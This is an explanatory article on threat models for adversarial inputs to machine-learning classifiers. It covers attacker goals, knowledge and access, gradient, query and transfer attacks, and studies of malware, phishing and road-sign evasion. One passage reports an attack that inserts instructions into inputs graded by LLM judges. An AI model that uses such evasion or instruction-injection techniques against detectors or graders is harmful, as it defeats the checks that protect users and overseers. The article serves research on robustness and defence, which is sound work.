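# Threat models for testing robustness with adversarial inputs: attacker access, norm-bounded changes and clean accuracy

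## What is an adversarial input, and what must a threat model state?

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed, usually very slightly, to make the model give a wrong output. In the standard example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". The intention matters because random changes of the same size rarely do much harm.

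Researchers use adversarial inputs to find out how badly a model can fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024 on attacks against machine learning and defences against them. A typical test produces a percentage, such as the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack. That percentage is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change.

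### The classifier and the perturbation

An image classifier is a function $f$ that maps a list of $m$ pixel values to one of $k$ labels. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so an input $x$ is a list of 784 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the label is one of ten digits. When $f$ is a neural network, it also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes a score for each label from the input and the weights, then outputs the label with the highest score.

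The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. It is close to zero when the correct label gets nearly all the score and grows as the score shifts to wrong labels. (Strictly, the loss is computed from the model's scores, not just its predicted label, but this notation is a common shorthand.) Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the weights in many small steps. Each step uses a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changed.

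An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. For an MNIST digit, this is a list of 784 slopes, one per pixel value. To push the model toward a wrong answer, the attacker raises pixel values where the slope is positive and lowers them where it is negative, since both changes increase the loss.

The change to $x$ is called the perturbation, $\delta$. It is a list of the same length as $x$, and the model receives $x + \delta$. If the threat model permits $\delta$ and the model gets $x + \delta$ wrong, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, noted that many papers also require the model to have been right about the original $x$, while some count any change of label as adversarial.

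Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Testing every perturbation is usually impossible, so the reported figure is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried, and a better attack can only lower it. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, distinguish robust accuracy from the attack success rate, which excludes inputs that the model misclassified before any attack.

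### From spam filters to neural networks

The first researchers to study adversarial inputs worked on spam. A simple statistical spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers learned to misspell words typical of spam and to pad their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the spammer gains from each message that gets through and loses something with each change, and so alters a message only when the gain exceeds the loss. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words a spammer needed. Against two filters trained on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. An attacker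 who could send test messages and see which ones passed needed only 30 words. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because so many spammers had already tried it that such words had become a sign of spam.

These filters were linear, meaning they only added up weights, and for a while it seemed that more complicated classifiers might be safe. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recounts a 2013 experiment by Šrndić and Laskov on detecting malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear classifier worked for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one, so its failure showed little about how well a better attack would work.

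The better attack came the same year, from a group that included both of them. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient of the classifier's score. They altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that the classifier took it for a 7, then attacked PDF malware detectors that counted keywords in a file. Adding keywords is easy but deleting them risks breaking the file, so the attack could only add. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their score hardly changed in regions far from the boundary between the classes and the attack had almost no gradient to follow there. The attack did far better against them once the researchers added a term that moved each file towards typical harmless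 ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon without thinking about security. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see what networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would change its label, expecting visible changes to the object or its background. The changes they found were almost invisible, and they found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". The team named these inputs "adversarial examples".

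The paper also compares crafted perturbations with random noise. One small network misread only 1.54% of ordinary MNIST test digits. Crafted perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on 4.3% of those digits.

### Goal, knowledge and capabilities

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Biggio and colleagues had used the same three headings in 2013, and NIST uses them in its taxonomy of attacks. Knowledge ranges from the whole model, including its weights (white-box), to at most its outputs (black-box). Capabilities are what the adversary can change and by how much. For adversarial inputs, the adversary can usually change only the input, and only within a small distance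 of the original.

A threat model must specify the attacker's goal, which is easy to leave vague. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, meaning $f(x + \delta) \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ beforehand and needs $f(x + \delta) = t$, as with the ostriches. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted goal is harder to reach, and a model tested only against targeted attacks will tend to look more robust than it is. In older security papers, a "targeted" attack is one aimed at particular samples or users, which is why Biggio and Roli write "error-specific" for targeted and "error-generic" for untargeted.

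Some attackers benefit from only one kind of error. Someone who writes malware wants the detector to pass it as harmless and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program. In the game defined by Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary can modify only malicious items and profits only when the classifier calls one of them innocent. A test for this kind of attack should count the malicious items that get through, but it should also limit false alarms, because a detector could catch every disguised file by flagging everything. Biggio and colleagues therefore fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.5% and reported how many malicious files got through as the permitted number of added keywords rose.

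The two 2013 papers also differ over how wrong the attacker wants the model to be. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest input that the model labels differently. Biggio and colleagues objected that this describes an attacker poorly, because a defender can stop a sample that has barely crossed the boundary by moving the threshold a little. Their attacker uses the whole perturbation allowance to make the model's error as confident as possible. The smallest perturbation is a sensible measure of a network's sensitivity, but Biggio and colleagues' version seems better for security.

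Threat models matter outside security too. Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If the claim is only that a classifier is robust, and a critic produces an altered image that the classifier gets wrong, the defender can always answer that the alteration was larger than the claim intended. If "robust" instead covers any change at all, the critic can refute the claim by painting a bus over a panda, without showing anything useful. An experiment can contradict a more specific claim, such as that the classifier keeps its label on a given image whenever no pixel value changes by more than 8/255.

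The evidence needed to contradict a robustness claim depends on the form of the claim. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the output on a given input. One counterexample does not refute a reported robust accuracy of 60%, because that figure already allows for failures on 40% of inputs. Challenging it requires an attack that lowers the percentage under the same assumptions. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may teach people a good deal about the model, but it does not break the defence, whose claim covers only attacks within those limits. For the same reason, it makes little sense to rank models by attack success rates from different threat models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about attacks with different objectives.

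### Three reasons for running the test

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing a model with adversarial inputs, and the tester's reason determines much of the threat model.

If someone may really attack the system, the test has to reflect what that attacker stands to gain, can access and must preserve. A malware author does not need to keep the change small as long as the program still does its damage, and an attacker who cannot access a spam filter's weights calls for a different test from one who can. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) says that anyone who studies a set of attack rules on security grounds should supply at least one sufficiently motivating example. Some commonly studied examples look weak by that standard. Carlini and colleagues concede that real adversaries may have little financial motive to make self-driving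 cars misread road signs.

Worst-case reliability is a reason with no attacker in it. An engineer may simply want to know whether a system ever fails, and random testing is bad at finding rare faults. Suppose a system fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0009995.$$

It would take about 700 million trials to have an even chance of seeing the failure. An adversary who searches for it may find it much sooner, and if a strong adversary searches and fails, that is good evidence that chance will not produce the failure either. This inference holds only for disturbances that the threat model covers, so the tester has to choose permitted changes that match what the system will encounter, such as sensor noise or odd lighting. Keeping the model secret does not prevent chance failures,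 so there is no reason to withhold knowledge of it from the simulated adversary. A successful attack proves that a failure exists but does not show how often it would occur without an adversary.

The remaining reason for testing is to compare models with human perception. On many image benchmarks models classify about as well as people, yet perturbations can often reduce a model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that people and machines reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they add that people who see an image only briefly also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples. For this purpose it hardly matters whether a real attacker could carry out the attack, but people must still give the right answer on the altered image. A tester can establish this only by asking people or by using a limit on the size of the perturbation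 as a proxy for their judgement.

### The standard threat model as a formula

Most of the research uses what Jung and Szyller call the established white-box threat model. The attacker knows everything about the trained model and its defence, and wants either any wrong label or a chosen one. The attacker may only add to the input a perturbation of norm at most $\epsilon$, where the norm measures the perturbation's overall size. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that this limit is not a complete theory of what looks similar to people, but values it for making the adversary's power explicit and reproducible.

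For the untargeted goal, the assumptions turn into a quantity that Zhao calls the robust risk and that Carlini and colleagues describe as the worst-case loss for a given budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an unaltered input, $y$ is its true label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which such pairs are drawn. The trained classifier is $f$, the loss is $L$, and the perturbation is $\delta$. The size of the perturbation is $\|\delta\|_p$, where $p$ specifies the norm, and the budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size the threat model permits. For each input, $\max$ gives the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages these losses over inputs. Because the formula averages the worst cases, a model can score well even if a few inputs are very easy to attack.

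When $\epsilon = 0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary expected loss. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs that the model mislabels under some permitted perturbation, which is one minus the robust accuracy. Since $\delta = 0$ is always permitted, every clean error is also a robust error, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs.

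The average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand test inputs. For most networks, though, nobody can compute the maximum exactly in reasonable time, so testers instead use the highest loss that their attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum.

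## What can the attacker change?

In the standard threat model, the attacker acts after training and can change only the model's inputs, not its weights, training data or surrounding code. This is input-space access, and security researchers call attacks that rely on it evasion attacks.

An attacker with access to the training data can carry out a poisoning attack, tampering with the data so that the model learns something wrong. This can include a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input. An attacker who controls the machine that runs the model could also flip bits in the stored weights. Carlini and colleagues place these attacks outside the scope of defences against adversarial inputs, because an attacker with no restrictions could trivially get around any defence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial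 Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) suggests that companies attach a cryptographic signature to each labelled training example so that later tampering can be detected, but this does not protect the finished model against an altered image.

### Direct control of the input

A typical experiment gives the attacker more freedom than the budget alone suggests. It starts from an image $x$ in the test set, which the attacker has to accept. The attack program then sets every pixel value separately and passes the resulting list of numbers straight to the model. The list must still be a valid image, so the attacker chooses from the set

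$$B(x) = \{\,x+\delta \;:\; \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\ \ 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1 \text{ for every pixel value } i\,\}.$$

The attacker must keep every pixel value within the valid range. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are pure black, with a value of 0, so the attacker can brighten them but not darken them. If the image has to be saved as an ordinary file, its pixel values are also rounded, usually to one of 256 levels. A budget of 8/255 then allows eight levels up or down, and a change of less than half a level is lost in the rounding.

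Carlini and colleagues say that researchers commonly assume, often implicitly, that the attacker has direct access to the model's input features. This assumption fits an attacker who uploads image files to a website that feeds them unaltered to a classifier. In many other settings the attacker has indirect control, changing a program, a road sign or a stream of network traffic from which the model's input features are then computed.

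### Programs that must still run

Many malware detectors first turn a file into a list of features, such as keyword counts. Write $\phi(z)$ for the features of a program $z$. An attacker who finds a perturbation $\delta$ that fools the classifier still needs a program $z'$ with

$$\phi(z') = \phi(z) + \delta,$$

and $z'$ must do the same damage as $z$. There may be no such program. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, accepts gradient attacks on such features only on the condition that the attacker can then build a file that has them.

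However, a program can work without staying close to the original. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for counting changed pixels or words in other fields. People decide the right label for an image or sentence, so the change must not alter what they see. People also often look at the same input as the machine and would notice heavy tampering. Neither reason applies to malware, because a file either does its damage or does not, and nobody viewing a web page can tell how much of a hidden comment in its code has changed.

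The team counted bytes anyway, because the number indicates how fragile a model is and helps in comparing defences. They attacked Magika, an open-source Google model that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Gmail used Magika to help decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment, so an attacker who made it misidentify a file could get the attachment sent to the wrong scanner. Changing 13 bytes caused a misidentification in 90% of cases. Against the defended version that Google has since deployed, a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also got test malware past the entire detection system.

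Magika reads raw bytes, so an attacker can control its input almost as directly as they could control the pixels of an image, as long as the program does not depend on the bytes they change.

### Printed objects and recorded sounds

Someone who tampers with a road sign controls paint and stickers. The pixels depend on the camera as well, along with the viewing angle, the distance and the light. If $T$ stands for everything that happens between the sign and the model, and $\delta$ is now the change to the sign itself, the attacker needs

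$$f(T(x+\delta)) \neq y$$

for most of the $T$ that occur in practice, and $T$ differs from one frame to the next. A faint pattern tends to get lost on the way. Hammel, in a 2024 conference talk on fooling road-sign recognition, gave two conditions for a pixel-level pattern to work: the input must reach the model bit for bit as the attacker made it, and the attacker needs white-box access. For a physical sign, Hammel recommended larger stickers, which withstand noise better, and a virtual setup in which to try many arrangements under different angles and lighting.

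Even with visible changes, physical attacks may work only in narrow conditions. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world. In one, researchers stuck a printed pattern on a hat to prevent a face-recognition system from recognising the wearer. The pattern worked much less well on models other than its original target, and such a strange sticker could itself draw attention. Another attack, which played a sound to fool a voice-verification system, apparently needed a room of known size and a particular distance between the speaker and the microphone.

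### Text, and images that come with text

An attacker can raise a pixel value by one level in 256 without anyone noticing, but cannot change a letter slightly. Threat models for text therefore limit the number of edits. Some limit the edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Others limit how many words the attacker can replace, usually with synonyms.

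These limits are rougher than a pixel budget. "The treatment was safe" and "the treatment was unsafe" differ by two characters but have opposite meanings, and a paraphrase can change nearly every word while keeping the meaning. Gradients are also harder to use. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. The gradient gives a direction in which to move that list, but the result usually doesn't match any token. Some attacks use the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then try a batch of them and keep the best. Nasr and colleagues adapted an algorithm of this kind from text to the bytes of a file.

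Maloyan (2026) argues in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that the image framework is hard to transfer to text because tokens are discrete and language models write one token at a time. The thesis includes attacks on judges, which are models that grade the answers of other models. An automated black-box search that combined token changes with paraphrasing succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. The attacker could insert instructions to the judge, a much looser rule than swapping a few synonyms, so these percentages are not comparable to figures for norm-bounded attacks on images.

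When a model accepts both images and text, the attacker can change either. Some phishing detectors, for example, examine a screenshot of a web page together with its address and underlying code. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested six detectors, some of which use all three sources, on 312,355 real phishing pages that imitated brands the detectors had on file. On average, the detectors missed 38.6% of the pages. Attackers' skill doesn't explain all of these misses, because Phishpedia, which uses all three sources, missed 25.5% with its original collection of logos but only 12.0% after the researchers added newer ones.

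### The objection that the game matches no real attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that most papers on defences study toy games that correspond to no specific security problem. They found well over fifty papers that followed the standard norm-bounded rules. They object only to work that claims to improve security, and not to research that uses small perturbations to find out how networks generalise.

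They propose sorting attackers by the inputs they are free to submit:

| Type of input | Starting point | What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A person cannot tell the input from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The same content, even if the change is obvious | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
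| Non-suspicious input | Free | It looks like a real input to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Free | It carries a certain kind of content or a working payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A limit on the size of the perturbation has little meaning for the last three types. For example, a spammer who creates an advertising image from scratch has no original image to measure the perturbation against.

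Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system whose attacker would need to make a change indistinguishable from the original input and, as of 2018, could not find one. A subtle change is often useful because it may delay detection or make the attack easier to deny, but an attacker whose subtle change fails can usually try an obvious one. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping or a thick border.

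Attackers also tend to have easier options. The usual example in 2018 was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works whatever model the car uses. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs even without attackers. At a checkpoint with a face-recognition camera and a guard, an intruder would do better with a realistic mask that fools both than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Raff and colleagues make the same argument about hospitals, where anyone able to alter a medical scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record.

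An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to perturb it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, did something similar for fun. They fooled it with pictures of things such as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

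Gilmer and colleagues also tested a model trained for the standard game against a less restricted attacker. They used the best defended MNIST model of the time, which was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel value. When they altered only the background around each digit, but by any amount, the digits stayed legible and the model's robust accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no access to the weights and took a median of six tries to find an error. This is good evidence that robustness to one set of changes can be useless against another, though MNIST is a very simple dataset and the model wasn't designed to withstand either attack.

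Goodfellow, a co-author, helped set up the standard game in 2014. According to the paper, he and his colleagues intended it as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to training directly on the norm in question, and they did not seem to carry over. Goodfellow adds in a footnote, however, that basic research on small perturbations may later matter for security.

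### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues relied mostly on plausible scenarios, whereas Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, experts had to check about 9,000 pages that scored close to the detector's threshold. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data.

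In a smaller set of 100 phishing pages that the detector had handled badly, the team found decades-old tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the set, reprints the team's counts of 20 appearances for cropping and 8 for background patterns. It also repeats the team's warning that these labels are guesses about intent, since only the attackers know what they were trying to do.

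Borderline pages are also a poor place to look for skilled use of gradients. An attacker of the sort that Biggio and colleagues described would change a page until the classifier rated it clearly harmless, so no expert would have been asked to check it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove it. They did establish that simple methods still work, which gives most attackers little reason to try anything harder.

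They explain this by the time and money an attack takes, which they think researchers measure badly. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method, but a count of queries leaves out people's time. Only three of 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, gave any cost in money.

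Real attackers also have to beat a whole system. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, many of which use rules that involve no machine learning, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may never learn which action led to detection.

Later field studies found much the same. Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 phishing pages that detectors had missed or misread and found logos that the phishers had deleted, recoloured or retyped, such as by writing "FACEBOOK" in capitals. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) studies malicious packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python code. The researchers' own disguises worked very well against the leading detectors. They then used adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed inputs chosen to raise its loss, but this caught only slightly more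 malware among live packages. They think this is because real attackers have so far made only limited use of such disguises.

This may change as defenders close off the easier routes. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the cheapest option against companies that improve only their ordinary security. They already recommend that governments, banks and firms that supply models to others work on robustness. One of their eight cases concerns Cylance, an antivirus product that anyone could buy and take apart. Adding strings from its list of trusted software to malicious files made them look harmless, a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies there. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that a rational attacker should have chosen the adversarial method against Gmail, because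 misleading the file-type model was easy, while hiding malware from the best scanners is laborious.

### Does failure in the bounded game carry over?

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept much of the objection. They call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and agree that it does not perfectly match real threats. They defend it because its precision helps researchers do principled work, and because they think failures under it are informative. A model that withstands bounded perturbations may still fall to a realistic attack, but they think a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

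Whether that is right depends on which inputs the real attacker can produce. Let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs the real attacker could submit in place of $x$, and let $B(x)$ be the bounded set defined earlier. If $A(x)$ contains all of $B(x)$, then

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f(x'),y) \;\ge\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f(x'),y),$$

because extra options cannot reduce the damage that an attacker is able to do. Any perturbation that fools the model in the laboratory is then available to the real attacker too. (Finding it is another matter, and depends on what the attacker knows.) The person who uploads image files directly is in this position, provided that the small changes leave the content intact. The Gmail attack comes close to it. The attacker could write the file's bytes directly and download the same weights that Gmail was using, and the model's weakness did turn into a weakness of the whole system.

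With indirect access, $A(x)$ may leave out the inputs on which the model fails. For example, a malware detector might add points for suspicious keywords and never subtract any, while the attacker can add keywords to a file but cannot remove them. Each addition leaves the score unchanged or raises it, so the attacker cannot edit a file that the detector catches into one that passes. A bounded test that lets the attacker lower any keyword count by one would still report failures for every file just above the threshold, even though the detector is safe from this attacker. The detector stays safe only until someone finds a way to hide keywords, for example by encrypting part of the file, since that adds new inputs to $A(x)$.

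*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks not particularly practical in network intrusion detection (spotting attacks in network traffic), because the features are highly correlated and constrained and outsiders are not meant to query the system. For example, if a detector uses the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size, a perturbation that changes only the average describes traffic that cannot exist. The paper regards simple changes made without gradients or queries as the more practical threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that modern models change over time, which makes them harder to attack, and that earlier reviews had ignored this.

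Road signs fall somewhere in between. A faint pattern that fools a classifier in a bounded test may not survive the camera, so the test does not prove that anyone could attack a real sign this way. Gilmer and colleagues describe the changes in a physical stop-sign attack as "far from subtle". A classifier that is sensitive to faint patterns may well be sensitive to stickers too, but stickers are a different perturbation, so finding out requires testing it with stickers, photographed from several angles and in different light.

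## What does the attacker know about the model?

Even if a perturbation that fools the model exists, the attacker may not be able to find it. An attacker with the model's weights can search for one efficiently. An attacker who can only send inputs and read the outputs needs many attempts, and one who cannot query the model at all has to search on a different model and hope that the perturbation also fools the target.

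### From full access to none

An attacker who has the model's weights can run it privately as often as they like. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. The main limit is computing time, which rarely matters for an ordinary classifier.

Gradients help an attacker less when part of the system has no useful ones. Suppose a defender cleans each image with a function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$, so that the system computes $f(g(x))$. If $g$ rounds off pixel values, most tiny changes to $x$ don't change its output, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a way around this for an attacker who can run $g$ but not differentiate it. The attacker uses the real $g$ to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if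 $g$ were a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attack works less well if this function approximates $g$ poorly. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if $g$ changed nothing.

A company that offers a model through a web interface usually shares neither weights nor code. If the interface returns a probability for every label, the attacker can measure the slopes by experiment, nudging one pixel value up and then down and comparing the losses:

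$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(f(x+h e_i),\,y) - L(f(x-h e_i),\,y)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is a perturbation that changes only pixel value $i$. Each pixel value takes two queries, so one gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and about 300,000 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Later query attacks need far fewer. The Square Attack adds square patches of noise at random and keeps the ones that raise the loss, and according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) it often needs only a few dozen queries. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested it against an undefended classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 36.6% with 100 queries per image, and to 0.2% with 1,000.

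Some interfaces return only the predicted label, such as "match" or "no match" from a face-recognition service. Most small changes to the input leave the label the same, so the attacker can't measure which ones bring the model closer to an error. Many label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original image, checking with each query that the label is still wrong, until the remaining difference is within the budget. *Random Logit Scaling* puts the number of queries in the thousands, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts it at up to tens of thousands. The queries are also highly similar to one another, so the service's operator can look for that similarity.

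Threat models for these attacks usually include a query budget, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) writes as $Q$. The budget can stand for several practical limits. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) mention caps set by the service, the price of each query and the attacker's wish not to look suspicious. Sometimes there is no limit. For example, a customer who runs a company's encrypted model inside a protected part of their own processor cannot read the weights but can query the model indefinitely.

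Many services fall between these cases and return probabilities for only the few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues found just one published attack designed for this setting, so they adapted the Square Attack to it. They allowed each attack up to 100,000 queries to produce a chosen wrong label using only the top label and its probability. The new attack clearly beat the old one but mostly lost to an attack that used only the label. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so having it does no harm, but a particular attack may use it badly.

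An attacker who cannot query the model can use a substitute. For example, a malware writer who has no access to the detector on the victim's computer can train or download another model for the same task, use its gradients to craft an adversarial input, and send that input to the real target. This is a transfer attack, and it often works even when the two models have different architectures (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections). Its success depends largely on how similar the models are. Many attackers could probably collect plenty of data that loosely resembles the target's training data, but none of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed assumed an attacker with this kind of data.

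Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms to produce 264 transfer attacks. The best of them reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to 0.0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. An attacker who could not query the target would not know which of the 264 to pick, although the team thinks a few queries would be enough to choose a good substitute. Other attacks combine transfer with queries, for example by using a substitute to find a promising starting point and then refining it with queries.

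### White, grey and black boxes

Authors agree that a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, but they define the other terms for attacker knowledge differently. NIST defines them by how much the attacker knows about the whole system. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which studies a defence placed in front of a classifier, defines them by what the attacker knows about the defence.

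| Term | NIST | Räber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Knows the full system, including its training data, architecture and training settings | Knows the defence fully and can compute gradients through it |
| Grey-box | Anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data | Knows the defence and can run it, but cannot compute gradients through it |
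| Black-box | Knows little or nothing, but may be able to send queries | Does not know that there is a defence, but can use the classifier's gradients |

The black-box attacker in the right-hand column has the classifier's weights, so it would be a grey-box attacker by NIST's definition. "Black-box robust accuracy" may therefore mean different things in different papers.

Another systematisation, *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), replaces the three labels with a list of what the attacker knows about the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. Within each category, it ranks one piece of information above another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Weights rank above probabilities because anyone with the weights can run the model, and probabilities rank above labels because the predicted label is the most probable one. Likewise, the exact architecture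 ranks above a list of possible architectures, and knowing a defence and its settings ranks above knowing only which defence it is. Some items, such as probabilities and the architecture, can't be ranked against each other because neither reveals the other, so the framework treats an attacker who has both as a separate case.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared results from recent papers to find how much damage each kind of information allows, which the ranking does not show. Undefended ImageNet models misclassified 99.5% of images under a label-only query attack and 98.5% under an attack that used probabilities. The best transfer attack reached 93.5%. It used the original training data and training method, but only a list of possible architectures. The models got about a quarter of the images wrong without any attack, and the attacks used different norms, so small gaps between these figures mean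 little. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that information about the training can make up for missing information about the model. They also complain that most of the transfer attacks they studied rely on the target's training method without listing it as an assumption.

They suggest that transfer attacks may be easier than people thought, partly because one did about as well on defended CIFAR-10 models as the white-box attacks. The evidence for this is weak because the attacks were tested on different models. Four of the five defended models in the transfer test had trained on adversarial inputs taken from other models, and they misclassified 41% to 52% of images under attack. On the fifth, which had ordinary adversarial training, the attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The best white-box attack raised the average error rate of twelve other defended models from about 12.5%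 to 42%.

### Why white-box access is the default

The usual argument for granting the attacker full knowledge comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this idea, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, to machine learning. They say it is unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even when the threat model assumes the attacker cannot see the weights.

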